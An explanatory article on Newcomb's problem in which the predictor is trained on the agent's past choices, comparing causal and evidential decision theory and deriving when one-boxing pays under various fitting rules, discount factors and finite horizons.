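# Newcomb's Problem with a Predictor Trained on the Agent's Past Choices

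## Newcomb's problem and what its single round is meant to separate

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and keeps the contents. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with a very good record forecasts the choice. It puts the million in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the predictor forecast.

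Philosophers care about the problem because two theories of rational choice give different answers to it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the action that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. Machine learning researchers have since turned the problem into an environment for software that learns over many rounds. If the predictor learns from the agent's earlier choices, taking one box now can help to fill the box in later rounds, which may give a causal decision theorist an ordinary reason to take one box. Whether the two theories still differ in the repeated version depends on why they differ in a single round.

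The payoffs are these:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

M is the prize that may be in the opaque box, K is the guaranteed prize in the transparent box, and r is the ratio K/M, which is 0.001 here.

The dominance argument for two-boxing is that the million is already in the opaque box or it is not, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column. The argument for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Many readers of *Scientific American* wrote in about the puzzle, and Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's count of the first 148 letters. Eighty-nine writers favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and most of the rest thought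 the set-up impossible or inconsistent. Many one-boxers thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that a two-boxer fully expects to end up with $1,000 and still thinks that taking both is best.

### The two formulas

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two theories as two ways of computing an expected payoff. With U for the payoff and D for the decision, the agent picks the action d that maximises

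EDT: E[U | D = d]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d)]

The EDT expression is the average payoff given that the agent in fact chooses d. The "do" in the CDT expression comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It stands for an intervention, in which something outside the situation sets the choice to d and only the things that the choice influences may change as a result. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes the operation as deleting the equation that normally determines the choice and replacing the choice with d in the other equations. Older versions of CDT don't use this operator, but they give the same recommendation in Newcomb's problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

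Take a predictor that is right 99% of the time, both for agents who take one box and for agents who take two. Under EDT the sums are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and the agent takes one box by a wide margin. For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. An intervention on the choice cannot alter what the predictor did earlier, so the same q appears in both lines:

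one box: q × $1,000,000

two boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever q is, so an agent takes both boxes whether it is almost sure that the opaque box is full or almost sure that it is empty.

The 99% is far more than the conflict needs. Let p be the predictor's accuracy. EDT favours one box when

pM > (1 − p)M + K

which rearranges to 2p > 1 + K/M, or

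p > (1 + r)/2

With r = 0.001 the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that it rises to 0.55 if M is only ten times K. Nozick thought that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts this, and notes that many philosophers state the problem with a predictor that is right only 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the agent whether it has a thousand dollars or a million. This is questionable for a person, but true by construction for a program whose payoff is just a number to maximise.

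### When the two theories can disagree

Both verdicts follow from a comparison with r. For EDT the relevant quantity is how much likelier a full box is given one-boxing than given two-boxing:

P(full | one box) − P(full | two boxes)

For CDT it is the same difference under interventions:

P(full | do(one box)) − P(full | do(two boxes))

Under each theory, the agent takes one box when that theory's difference exceeds r. In the standard problem with a 99% predictor, the evidential difference is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the causal difference is 0.

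If the predictor tosses a coin, the choice is not correlated with the prediction, so both differences are 0 and both theories favour two boxes. If a trapdoor instead empties the opaque box whenever the agent reaches for the transparent one, there is a correlation, but the choice produces it. The two differences are then equal, and both theories favour one box. The theories therefore conflict only if the choice is correlated with the prediction without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes the essential feature as an inferior act being correlated with a good state that it does not causally promote.

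A high success rate does not guarantee such a correlation. Suppose 99% of participants take both boxes and the predictor forecasts that everyone will. It is right 99% of the time, but because its forecast is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, the evidential difference is 0 and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal therefore requires the stated accuracy to hold separately among one-boxers and among two-boxers.

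The agent's choice must also remain correlated with the prediction given everything the agent knows about itself. Neal discusses a story in which a predictor has asked a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Her answer screens off her choice from the prediction, meaning that once she takes the answer into account, her choice gives her no further information about what the predictor did. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

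Nozick thought that a correlation between an act and something the act cannot influence is not a reason to act. Gardner's column includes his example of a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards scholarly life. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he takes up baseball because choosing academic life would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the career has no influence on who the father was. He also warned that a clear case cannot settle a hard one merely by resembling it. One-boxers ask, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?", a standard challenge that MacDermott and colleagues repeat. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem happens to reward irrational people. Neither side has persuaded the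 other in more than fifty years.

### The causal graph of one round

MacDermott and colleagues draw the problem as a graph whose arrows stand for direct causal influence. The nodes are the agent's disposition to take one box or two, the prediction, the choice and the payoff. One arrow runs from the disposition to the prediction, because the predictor studies what kind of agent it is dealing with, and another runs to the choice, because agents tend to act as they are disposed to. The choice and the prediction each send an arrow to the payoff. No arrow joins the choice and the prediction. As Sjölander explains, the choice comes too late to affect the prediction, and the agent cannot react to a prediction it never sees. The choice and the prediction match because the disposition causes both.

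An EDT calculation uses every connection in the graph. The choice is evidence about the agent's disposition, and therefore about the prediction, which bears on the payoff. In a CDT calculation, the intervention cuts the arrow from disposition to choice. The choice is then no longer evidence about the disposition or the prediction, and it affects the payoff only through the direct arrow between them.

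A hypothetical example shows the difference. A thousand people take part, 500 of them disposed each way, and everyone acts as disposed. The predictor judges 99% of each group correctly, so it fills 495 boxes for the one-boxers and 5 for the two-boxers. One-boxers win $990,000 on average and two-boxers win $11,000, which are the EDT figures. If an experimenter instead waits until the predictor has filled the boxes and then assigns each person a choice by coin toss, the 500 full boxes are, on average, split evenly between the two groups. People told to take one box then average $500,000 and people told to take both average $501,000, which is the $1,000 difference that CDT counts. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using this sort of randomised trial to measure what a CDT agent needs to know, provided the predictor cannot foresee the assignment.

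In the graph, whatever shapes the agent's disposition also shapes the prediction. Sjölander includes an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction and considers a policy-maker who could teach a whole population one theory. If teaching EDT instead of CDT raises the chance of a full box by more than r, the EDT population ends up richer. A causal decision theorist can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition in advance, but not rational to one-box once the boxes are in place.

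Neal therefore requires that nobody can change the contents after the prediction, and that the agent has ample time to think between the prediction and the choice, so that its deliberation cannot affect the prediction. He also requires that only the money from a single episode matter to the participants. They must have no motive to try to influence a later prediction, which he thinks probably means that nobody may take part twice. This condition is easy to take for granted in a thought experiment, but software that learns by trial and error violates it because it has to play more than once.

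### Building the problem for a learning program

The relevant branch of machine learning is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by acting and observing the rewards it receives. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic setup as an agent interacting with an external environment.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. The rule can be random, for example "take one box with probability 0.8". Training changes the policy.

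A reward is the number the agent receives after an action, and the agent's goal is to maximize its total reward. In Newcomb's problem, the reward is the amount of money the agent receives.

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much next round's reward counts relative to this round's. With γ = 0.9, $1,000 counts as $900 if it comes one round later and $810 if it comes two rounds later. With γ = 0, only the current round's reward counts.

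In a repeated environment, the agent faces the same situation more than once. In each round of a repeated Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes a new prediction and fills the box or leaves it empty, and the agent makes a new choice.

A philosopher can stipulate that the predictor is 99% accurate, but a programmer has to compute its forecast from something. The shortest program would wait for the agent's choice and then fill the box to match it 99% of the time. The choice would then cause the contents, and both theories would favour taking one box. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that if the predictor has a fixed accuracy about the action itself and the agent does not randomise unpredictably, the problem fits the ordinary mathematical model of a learning environment, in which the reward depends on the action and not separately on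 the policy.

To keep the original order of events, the program must compute its forecast before the agent acts, from material that already exists. It usually uses either the agent's past choices, which makes it a history-fitted predictor, or the agent's current policy, which makes it a policy-reading predictor. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a setup similar to the first, in which an agent plays each round of a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.) Bell and colleagues use a policy-reading predictor. So do Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who treat Newcomb's problem as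 an environment that responds to the agent's policy. With a history-fitted predictor, the agent's choice in this round joins the record from which the program computes the next forecast.

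## How a predictor fitted to past choices creates a causal path

Suppose a program runs Newcomb's problem once a day with the same agent and records its choices. On Monday the agent takes one box. The program adds this choice to the record, recalculates its forecast from the updated record, and then fills Tuesday's opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly. On Tuesday the agent chooses without seeing inside the box and collects its money, and the program records that choice too. Monday's choice therefore partly determines what is in Tuesday's box, although it came too late to affect Monday's.

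Some notation makes this easier to follow over many rounds. Let a(t) be 1 if the agent takes one box in round t and 0 if it takes both. The forecast p(t) is the probability that the program gives to one-boxing in round t, and b(t) is 1 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty. The agent's reward in round t is

M × b(t) + K × (1 − a(t))

The program works out p(t) from the choices a(1) to a(t−1), so it has finished with round t's box before the agent picks a(t).

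The agent's choice can affect its own later boxes only if the predictor uses that agent's own past choices. The predictor that Neal considers most realistic uses other people's. It sorts participants into categories, such as college-educated people with high blood pressure, and predicts whichever action has been more common in each person's category. If such a predictor keeps adding new participants to its data, each person's choice can affect the boxes of later participants. That effect gives no one a reason to take one box, because Neal stipulates that participants don't care what anyone else receives.

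### The graph over many rounds

MacDermott and colleagues restrict their graphs to problems with a single decision. To extend the graph to a history-fitted predictor, one draws a copy for each round and adds the record that connects them. Two arrows leave the choice in round t. One goes to that round's reward, since taking both boxes adds K. The other goes to the record, and from there the path continues:

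a(t) → record → p(t+1) → b(t+1) → reward in round t+1

The record also carries a(t) forward to rounds t+2, t+3 and so on, for as long as the program keeps using it. No path leads from a(t) to b(t), because every arrow points forward in time and the program reads the new entry only when it prepares a later box.

In the causal graph, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to each of its choices. The single-round graph also has an arrow directly from the policy to the prediction, but a predictor fitted to the agent's history has access only to the choices that the policy produced earlier. A steady agent's choices still match the predictions, because the same policy produced both the recorded choices and the current one.

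To find what a choice causes, one can intervene on a(t), as Sjölander describes, and recalculate everything downstream of it. The earlier record, the forecast p(t) and the box b(t) stay the same. The reward in round t changes, and every later forecast, box and reward may change too. For an agent that counts only this round's money, the problem is the same as the standard one, and CDT still favours taking both boxes. An agent that also counts later rounds needs to know how much one entry in the record changes later forecasts.

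### Four ways to fit the forecast and two ways to fill the box

That depends on how the program turns the record into a forecast. The table gives four simple rules. Its last column shows how much higher the forecast for round t+k is if the agent took one box in round t instead of both, with all its other choices the same.

| Fitting rule | Next forecast | Effect of one choice, k rounds later |
| --- | --- | --- |
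| Copy the last choice | p(t+1) = a(t) | 1 in the next round, then 0 |
| Exponential average | p(t+1) = (1−α)p(t) + αa(t) | α(1−α)^(k−1) |
| Whole-record frequency | p(t+1) = (n+1)/(t+2), where n is the number of one-boxing rounds so far | 1/(t+k+1) |
| Retraining in batches of B rounds | share of one-boxing in the last complete batch | 1/B in each round of the next batch, otherwise 0 |

The update rate α is the weight that the exponential average gives to the newest choice. With α = 1, the rule copies the last choice. With α = 0.2, one choice moves the next forecast by 0.2, the one after that by 0.16, and the one after that by 0.128, with its effect continuing to shrink as newer choices enter the average.

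The extra 1 and 2 in the frequency rule's formula make the forecast start at one half and keep it from reaching exactly 0 or 1. The rule gives every past choice the same weight, however old, so each choice matters less as the record grows. The choice in round 100 moves the next forecast by 1/102.

Under batch retraining, a choice affects the forecast only after its batch ends. With batches of five, a choice in round 1 has no effect until round 6, and it then shifts the forecast by 0.2 for five rounds. A choice in round 5 also takes effect in round 6. If retraining takes time, both effects start later.

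Under copying, exponential averaging and batch retraining, the shifts that one choice causes add up to 1 over all later rounds, so a lower update rate spreads the influence over more rounds without reducing the total. Under the frequency rule, the total is 1/(t+2) + 1/(t+3) + …, which grows without limit, though very slowly.

The program also needs a rule for acting on its forecast. It can fill the box with a probability equal to the forecast, so that a forecast of 0.7 gives a 70% chance of a full box. Neal reports a single-round version of this rule from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which the predictor forecasts the probability with which the agent will randomise. Alternatively, the program can fill the box whenever the forecast is at least one half. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty if the agent randomises. A history-fitted predictor would have trouble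 applying that rule, because a mixed record could come from a coin toss or from an agent that keeps changing its mind.

Under proportional filling, every choice slightly changes the chance of a full box later, because any shift in the forecast shifts that chance by the same amount. Under the one-half rule, a choice changes a later box only if it moves the forecast across one-half. An agent whose forecast is far above one-half can therefore take both boxes occasionally without losing a full box. A later section considers how far the agent can exploit this.

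The filling rule also affects how accurate the predictor looks. If an agent one-boxes at random 80% of the time and the program has correctly estimated that rate, then under proportional filling the box matches the choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Under the one-half rule the box is always full, so it matches the choice 80% of the time but is wrong every time the agent takes both boxes.

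### Ten rounds of an example

In the table below, an agent takes both boxes for three rounds and then takes one box for seven. All four rules start from a forecast of 0.5, the exponential average uses α = 0.2, and the batches are five rounds long. Each row shows the forecast the program used to fill that round's box.

| Round | Choice | Copy | Exponential | Whole record | Batches of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
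| 1 | both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | both | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | both | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | one | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | one | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 6 | one | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 7 | one | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 8 | one | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 9 | one | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | one | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

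In the exponential column with the one-half rule, the agent gets $1,001,000 in round 1 because the starting forecast happens to fill the box. It gets $1,000 in each of rounds 2 and 3. It then switches to one box and gets nothing in rounds 4 and 5, because the forecast still reflects its earlier choices. From round 6 on, it gets $1,000,000 per round.

An intervention on round 4 makes the agent take both boxes there and leaves its other nine choices as they are. The forecasts and boxes in rounds 1 to 4 don't change, and the agent gains $1,000 in round 4. But the forecast falls from 0.40 to 0.20 in round 5, from 0.52 to 0.36 in round 6, and from 0.62 to 0.49 in round 7. The boxes in rounds 6 and 7, which would have been full, are now empty, so the agent loses $2,000,000. By round 8 the forecast is 0.59 and the box is full again.

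With proportional filling, the same intervention costs the agent about $738,000 on average by round 10, or 0.74 of a full box. Timing matters much more under the one-half rule. If the agent takes both boxes in round 9 instead, the forecast for round 10 drops from 0.80 to 0.60, which is still above one-half, so the box stays full. Taking both boxes in round 10 gains the agent $1,000 with no later loss, because the example has no round 11.

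### Accuracy depends on the agent staying the same

The table also shows how badly these predictors do when the agent changes. Under the one-half rule, copying gets two of the ten rounds wrong, the exponential average three, the whole-record frequency four and batch retraining eight. Batch retraining fills the box while the agent is taking both, then leaves it empty in rounds 6 to 10 because the agent mostly two-boxed in the first batch.

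The ten-round example is a hard test for the predictor because the agent switches. If the agent never changed its behaviour, all of these rules would soon be almost perfect. But a program can reach a 99% success rate just because the agent has a steady habit, so the rate is little evidence of what would happen if the agent broke the habit. After a hundred rounds of one-boxing, the program will almost certainly fill the next box, and it will be wrong if the agent then takes both. A full box is very likely for a habitual one-boxer, but not necessarily for any agent that takes one box today. Under the frequency rule, a long record makes the problem worse. An agent that has taken both boxes for a hundred rounds must take one box for another hundred before the forecast returns to one half. An exponential average with α = 0.2 needs only four rounds, even starting from zero.

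### One action or a change of policy

The intervention on round 4 changed one entry in the record and left the agent's other choices alone, which is reasonable for an agent with a fixed plan. But a learning program's reward in one round can change its policy, and therefore its later choices. A single choice then affects later forecasts in two ways. It adds a data point to the record, and it may also lead to a training update that changes all the data that follow.

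MacDermott and colleagues draw the decision and the rule that produces it as separate nodes, so one can intervene on either. In their single-round graph, only an intervention on the rule affects the prediction. With a predictor fitted to past choices, both interventions affect later predictions, but in different ways.

With the same exponential average (α = 0.2), an agent that one-boxes at random half the time raises the next forecast by 0.2 if it takes one box instead of both in a single round. The difference shrinks to 0.08 after five rounds and 0.03 after ten. If a training update instead raises the agent's probability of one-boxing from 0.5 to 0.6 and the new policy stays in place, the next forecast rises by only 0.02 on average. This difference grows to 0.07 after five rounds and 0.09 after ten, and approaches 0.1. A modest change of policy therefore has less effect than a single action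 at first, but its effect lasts as long as the policy does.

Anyone analyzing the repeated problem has to specify what the agent is choosing. An agent that treats each round as a separate decision should count only the effect of adding one data point to the predictor's training data, unless it thinks today's choice will also affect its later ones. The engineer who trains the agent, or an agent picking a rule to follow from now on, should count the whole lasting shift in the predictions.

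The policy-reading predictor of Aryal and colleagues shows the difference from the other side. Their agent picks a policy, draws an action from it and passes both to the environment. If the policy one-boxes with probability x and the predictor has accuracy c, it predicts one-boxing with probability

(2c − 1)x + (1 − c)

With c = 0.9, raising x from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the chance of that prediction from 0.50 to 0.58 in the same round. The action the agent draws doesn't affect that prediction or later ones. A history-fitted predictor, by contrast, can't respond to a new policy until the agent has acted on it, but it responds to every action, including one that an unchanged policy produced by chance.

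### Versions from online forums

Several people on discussion forums have tried to program Newcomb's problem or rewrite it as a series of rounds. In the thread *Newcomb's paradox simulation*, a programmer asks how to write a simulation that would support taking both boxes. Whenever the programmer let the player's choice vary independently of the prediction, the predictor stopped being accurate. One commenter suggests the whole-record frequency rule, (n+1)/(t+2), as above. The player sets a probability of one-boxing and watches the forecast converge to it. The commenter also notices that each choice would then cause a later box to be full or empty, which is the causal path in the graph above. The player keeps the same probability throughout, so the sketch doesn't cover a change of policy or the errors that follow.

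The same commenter also suggests a version in which the player draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes both boxes if it is at or below a cutoff. The predictor learns the number too, so it only needs to estimate the cutoff. If the cutoff doesn't change, the predictor can forecast individual choices correctly even though they look random. Another commenter proposes a predictor that uses only the first N runs. Choices up to round N then influence later boxes, but choices after it do not, so a player who changes strategy at that point can keep the benefit of its earlier record.

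Another forum author "unrolls" the problem into repeated rounds, with the predictor basing each prediction on the player's previous choice. The player decides once, at the start, by setting up a simple program that repeats the same choice forever. The predictor in effect plays tit-for-tat, the strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma of copying the other player's last move. A program that always takes one box does better against it than one that always takes both. The author then collapses the rounds back into a single game and concludes that the player should take one box in the original problem too.

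That last step doesn't follow. One-boxing pays in the unrolled version because each choice fills the next box, and the original problem has no next box. The comparison also covers only two fixed policies and leaves out an agent that can choose afresh each round. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, starts from the same resemblance, which he credits to the philosopher David Lewis, but recommends one box if the problem repeats an indefinite number of times and both boxes if it happens once. He thinks Nozick's description is ambiguous between the two cases. He explains the predictor's success by the symmetry of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who want to maximise their payoffs will behave alike. A history-fitted predictor doesn't need this explanation, because it has no payoffs of its own and matches the agent's choices by following the agent's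 record.

A third design tries to keep the single round. The player goes through a random number of practice rounds, at most 25, and then plays one round for money without warning. The program fills the box for that round if the player took one box in most of the practice rounds. Practice was also meant to continue until about nine-tenths of the choices were the same, but in the posted code mixed choices can end it early. The player can't tell practice rounds from the paid one, so any given choice might be a practice choice that affects whether the box gets filled, or the paid choice, made after the program has already filled the box or left it empty. A causal decision theorist would have to weigh those two possibilities, and the programmer doesn't do the calculation.

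## When one-boxing pays for a causal decision theorist

The calculation that the programmer left out is short if the program fills the paid box with a probability equal to its forecast, instead of by majority. Suppose there are 20 practice rounds, the player has lost count of them, and the forecast is the share of practice rounds in which the player took one box. There is a 20 in 21 chance that the next choice is a practice choice, in which case taking one box raises the chance of a full box by 1/20, which is worth $50,000. There is a 1 in 21 chance that it is the paid choice, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. On average, one-boxing therefore gains $47,619 and costs $47.62. A causal decision theorist takes one box, and would do so whenever M is larger than K.

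In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the agent is paid in every round, and each choice also becomes training data for the predictor. One-boxing costs K now but makes the opaque box more likely to be full in later rounds. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the agent cares about those rounds and how quickly the predictor revises its forecast. Philosophers have mostly ignored this trade-off. Neal mentions that J. L. Mackie considered repeated play in 1977 but thought it was not in the spirit of the problem.

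### The general condition

Let e(k) be the amount by which one-boxing in round t, instead of two-boxing, raises the forecast k rounds later and with it, under proportional filling, the chance of a full box. The increase is worth M × e(k) when the round arrives, and γ^k × M × e(k) from the standpoint of round t. Adding up the later rounds and dividing by M, one-boxing pays when

γe(1) + γ²e(2) + γ³e(3) + … > r

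The left side is the discounted influence of the choice on later boxes. Repetition adds this influence to the causal difference of a single round, which was 0. Substituting each fitting rule into the formula gives its threshold. These thresholds are derived from the model and assume that the agent knows the fitting rule and values money in proportion to its amount.

Under all four fitting rules, changing one entry in the record shifts a later forecast by the same amount whatever the other entries are. The agent can therefore decide each round separately, without knowing what it will do in later rounds.

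With an exponential average and no last round, whether one-boxing pays also doesn't depend on whether the agent is choosing a single action or a lasting policy. A permanent switch to one-boxing is a series of single switches. Each costs K and has the same discounted influence counted from its own round, so if one of them pays, they all do.

### Copying the last choice, with and without a delay

A predictor that copies the last choice has e(1) = 1 and no effect after that, so the condition is

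γ > r

With the standard prizes, an agent takes one box if it values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent now. With prizes of $10 and $5, r is 0.5, so the agent has to value next round's dollar at more than 50 cents now to take one box.

If the program needs time to process the record, a choice may not reach the forecast until d rounds later. The condition becomes

γ^d > r

or, solving for the delay, d < ln r / ln γ. An agent with γ = 0.99 keeps taking one box at delays of up to 687 rounds when r = 0.001, but only up to 68 rounds when r = 0.5. With γ = 0.9 the limits fall to 65 rounds and 6. The logarithm makes the longest tolerable delay fairly insensitive to the prizes: a 500-fold increase in r shortens it only about tenfold.

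### Exponential averages

For an exponential average, the discounted terms form a geometric series, whose first term is αγ and in which each term is γ(1−α) times the one before. The condition is

αγ / (1 − γ(1−α)) > r

which rearranges to

γ > r / (α + r(1−α))

Setting α = 1 gives back γ > r, the condition for copying.

With a slow predictor (α = 0.01) and an agent with γ = 0.9, one-boxing raises the next forecast by only one percentage point. That is worth $10,000 in the next round, or $9,000 discounted to the present. The following two rounds add $8,019 and $7,145 in present value. The total over all future rounds is 0.009/0.109 = 0.0826 of a full box, or about $82,600, against a cost of $1,000. About half of this value comes from the next six rounds.

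If the prizes are $10 and $5 and the agent and predictor stay the same, the discounted influence is still 0.0826, but it is now worth only 83 cents. One-boxing costs the agent $5, so it takes both boxes. It would take one box only if γ were above 0.5/0.505, or about 0.990. At γ = 0.99 exactly, the expected gain from later boxes is $4.97, three cents less than the $5 it would give up.

The table gives the value that γ has to exceed for other combinations.

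| Update rate α | r = 0.001 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (copies the last choice) | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.357 | 0.833 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.917 | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

The middle column matters because, as Neal notes, some philosophers set M at only 100 or 10 times K, perhaps to make it more plausible that each extra dollar is worth the same. This hardly affects the conflict between the theories in a single round. But in the repeated problem with α = 0.01, cutting M from 1,000 to 10 times K raises the required γ from 0.091 to 0.917.

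A low update rate works against one-boxing only through discounting, because it delays the influence of a choice, which arrives on average 1/α rounds later, without reducing the total. An agent that doesn't discount at all, in a run without end, takes one box at every update rate above zero as long as r is below 1. For an agent that does discount, the condition can also be solved for the update rate:

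α > r(1−γ) / (γ(1−r))

With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.5, α has to exceed 0.11. With the same γ and the standard prizes, α has to exceed only about 1/9,000, so this agent can have enough reason to take one box even if the predictor adjusts very little after each choice.

### Batches and whole-record frequencies

Under batch retraining, the answer can change from round to round within a batch. With batches of B rounds, a choice in position j of its batch first affects a forecast B − j + 1 rounds later, and then shifts B forecasts by 1/B each. Its discounted influence is

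γ^(B−j+1) × (1 − γ^B) / (B(1−γ))

With B = 5 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.48 for the first choice in a batch and 0.54, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.74 for the other four. If r = 0.5, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes on the first choice of every batch and one box on the other four. The forecast settles at 0.8, and the agent finds a full box four times out of five.

Large batches can lead the agent to take both boxes in some rounds, even with the standard prizes. At γ = 0.9 and B = 50, one-boxing in the first round of a batch is worth $1,025 in later boxes, just above the $1,000 it costs. At B = 51, it is worth about $905, so the agent takes both boxes in that round but still takes one box later in the batch.

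Under the whole-record frequency, an early choice has more influence than a late one because it counts in more forecasts. Suppose the run lasts T rounds and the agent doesn't discount. One-boxing in round t raises the remaining forecasts by

1/(t+2) + 1/(t+3) + … + 1/(T+1)

in total. For long runs this sum is close to ln(T/t), so one-boxing pays while ln(T/t) > r, which means until about round

T × e^(−r)

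The agent takes one box for the first 61% of the run when r = 0.5, and for the first 99.9% when r = 0.001. In a run of 10,000 rounds, summing the terms exactly puts the last one-boxing round at 6,064 when r = 0.5 and at 9,990 when r = 0.001. With r = 0.5, the forecast then declines slowly as the two-boxing rounds enter the record, and it is still 0.61 when the program fills the final box.

An agent that discounts the future eventually stops taking one box against this predictor, even if the run never ends. Its discounted influence in round t is less than γ/((1−γ)(t+2)), which shrinks towards zero as the record grows. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the agent takes one box through round 9 and both boxes from round 10 on. By round 100, the chance of a full box has fallen to about 10%. With the standard prizes, the same agent keeps taking one box until about round 9,000.

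Whether a causal decision theorist should take one box when the problem repeats depends on the payoffs, the agent's patience and the predictor's update rate. Schmidt-Petri recommends one box whenever the problem repeats an indefinite number of times. For an agent with γ = 0.9 facing an exponential average with α = 0.01, this advice is right when the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000 but wrong when they are $10 and $5. The standard prizes hide this dependence because their ratio, r = 0.001, is so small that even an impatient agent facing a slow predictor should take one box.

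### A known last round against a mechanical predictor

Suppose the agent knows the run will last exactly ten rounds. In round 10, no later box depends on the agent's choice, so the agent takes both boxes. This might seem to remove the reason for one-boxing in round 9 too, then in round 8, and so on back to round 1.

In a ten-round game against a predictor that copies the agent's last choice, a causal decision theorist takes one box in the first nine rounds and both in the last, as long as γ > r. The program fills round 10's box if the agent took one box in round 9, and the agent then collects the million whatever it does in round 10. Its plan to take both boxes in round 10 therefore gives it no reason to take both in round 9. If the program starts from a forecast of 0.5 and the agent doesn't discount, its expected total is $9,501,000, compared with $510,000 for an agent that takes both boxes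 in every round.

With slower rules the final stretch of two-boxing can be longer. If copying has a delay of d rounds, the agent takes both boxes in the last d rounds, since none of those choices reaches a forecast in time. Under an exponential average with m rounds still to come and no discounting, the influence of a choice is

1 − (1−α)^m

With r = 0.5, the agent two-boxes in the last four rounds when α = 0.2 and in the last 69 when α = 0.01. With the standard prizes, it two-boxes only in the last round at either update rate. Under an exponential average, the length of this final two-boxing stretch doesn't depend on the length of the run, provided the run is longer than the stretch, but under the frequency rule it grows in proportion to the run.

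### A predictor that reasons about the agent's incentives

A different kind of predictor could ignore the record and work out what the agent has reason to do. Suppose it is given the prizes, the number of rounds and the fact that the agent follows CDT, and suppose the agent knows how it makes its forecasts. In round 10 the agent will take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty whatever happened earlier. The agent knows this in round 9, so it sees no later gain from one-boxing and takes both boxes. The predictor follows the same reasoning and leaves round 9's opaque box empty too. The same argument applies to every earlier round, so the agent takes both boxes ten times and gets $10,000 in total.

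Game theorists call this argument backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* presents it for a prisoner's dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds, in which two players who know each other to be rational should defect in every round. Each of those players defects to increase its own payoff. The Newcomb predictor gets no payoff from the boxes, but the result is the same if its only objective is accuracy.

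In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn, a causal decision theorist who accepts two-boxing in a single round, describes how the hope of influencing later rounds fails. A player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might cooperate now to make the other player more likely to cooperate in the next round. But the other player will cooperate then only if doing so makes cooperation more likely in the round after that, and so on. The last round has no later round to influence, so this reason to cooperate fails there and, by backward induction, in every earlier round. Spohn thought similar considerations should apply to the repeated Newcomb's problem. He also proposed a way to break the induction, but withdrew it in *Dependency Equilibria*.

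The two predictors give opposite results because only one of them uses the record. When the predictor copies the agent's previous choice, every choice but the last causally affects the next box, whatever the agent expects to do later. When the predictor reasons from incentives, the forecast for round 10 is the same whatever the agent did in round 9, so the agent faces the single-round problem ten times. In the prisoner's dilemma, copying corresponds to tit for tat, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the best reply to that strategy is to keep cooperating, provided future payoffs carry enough weight.

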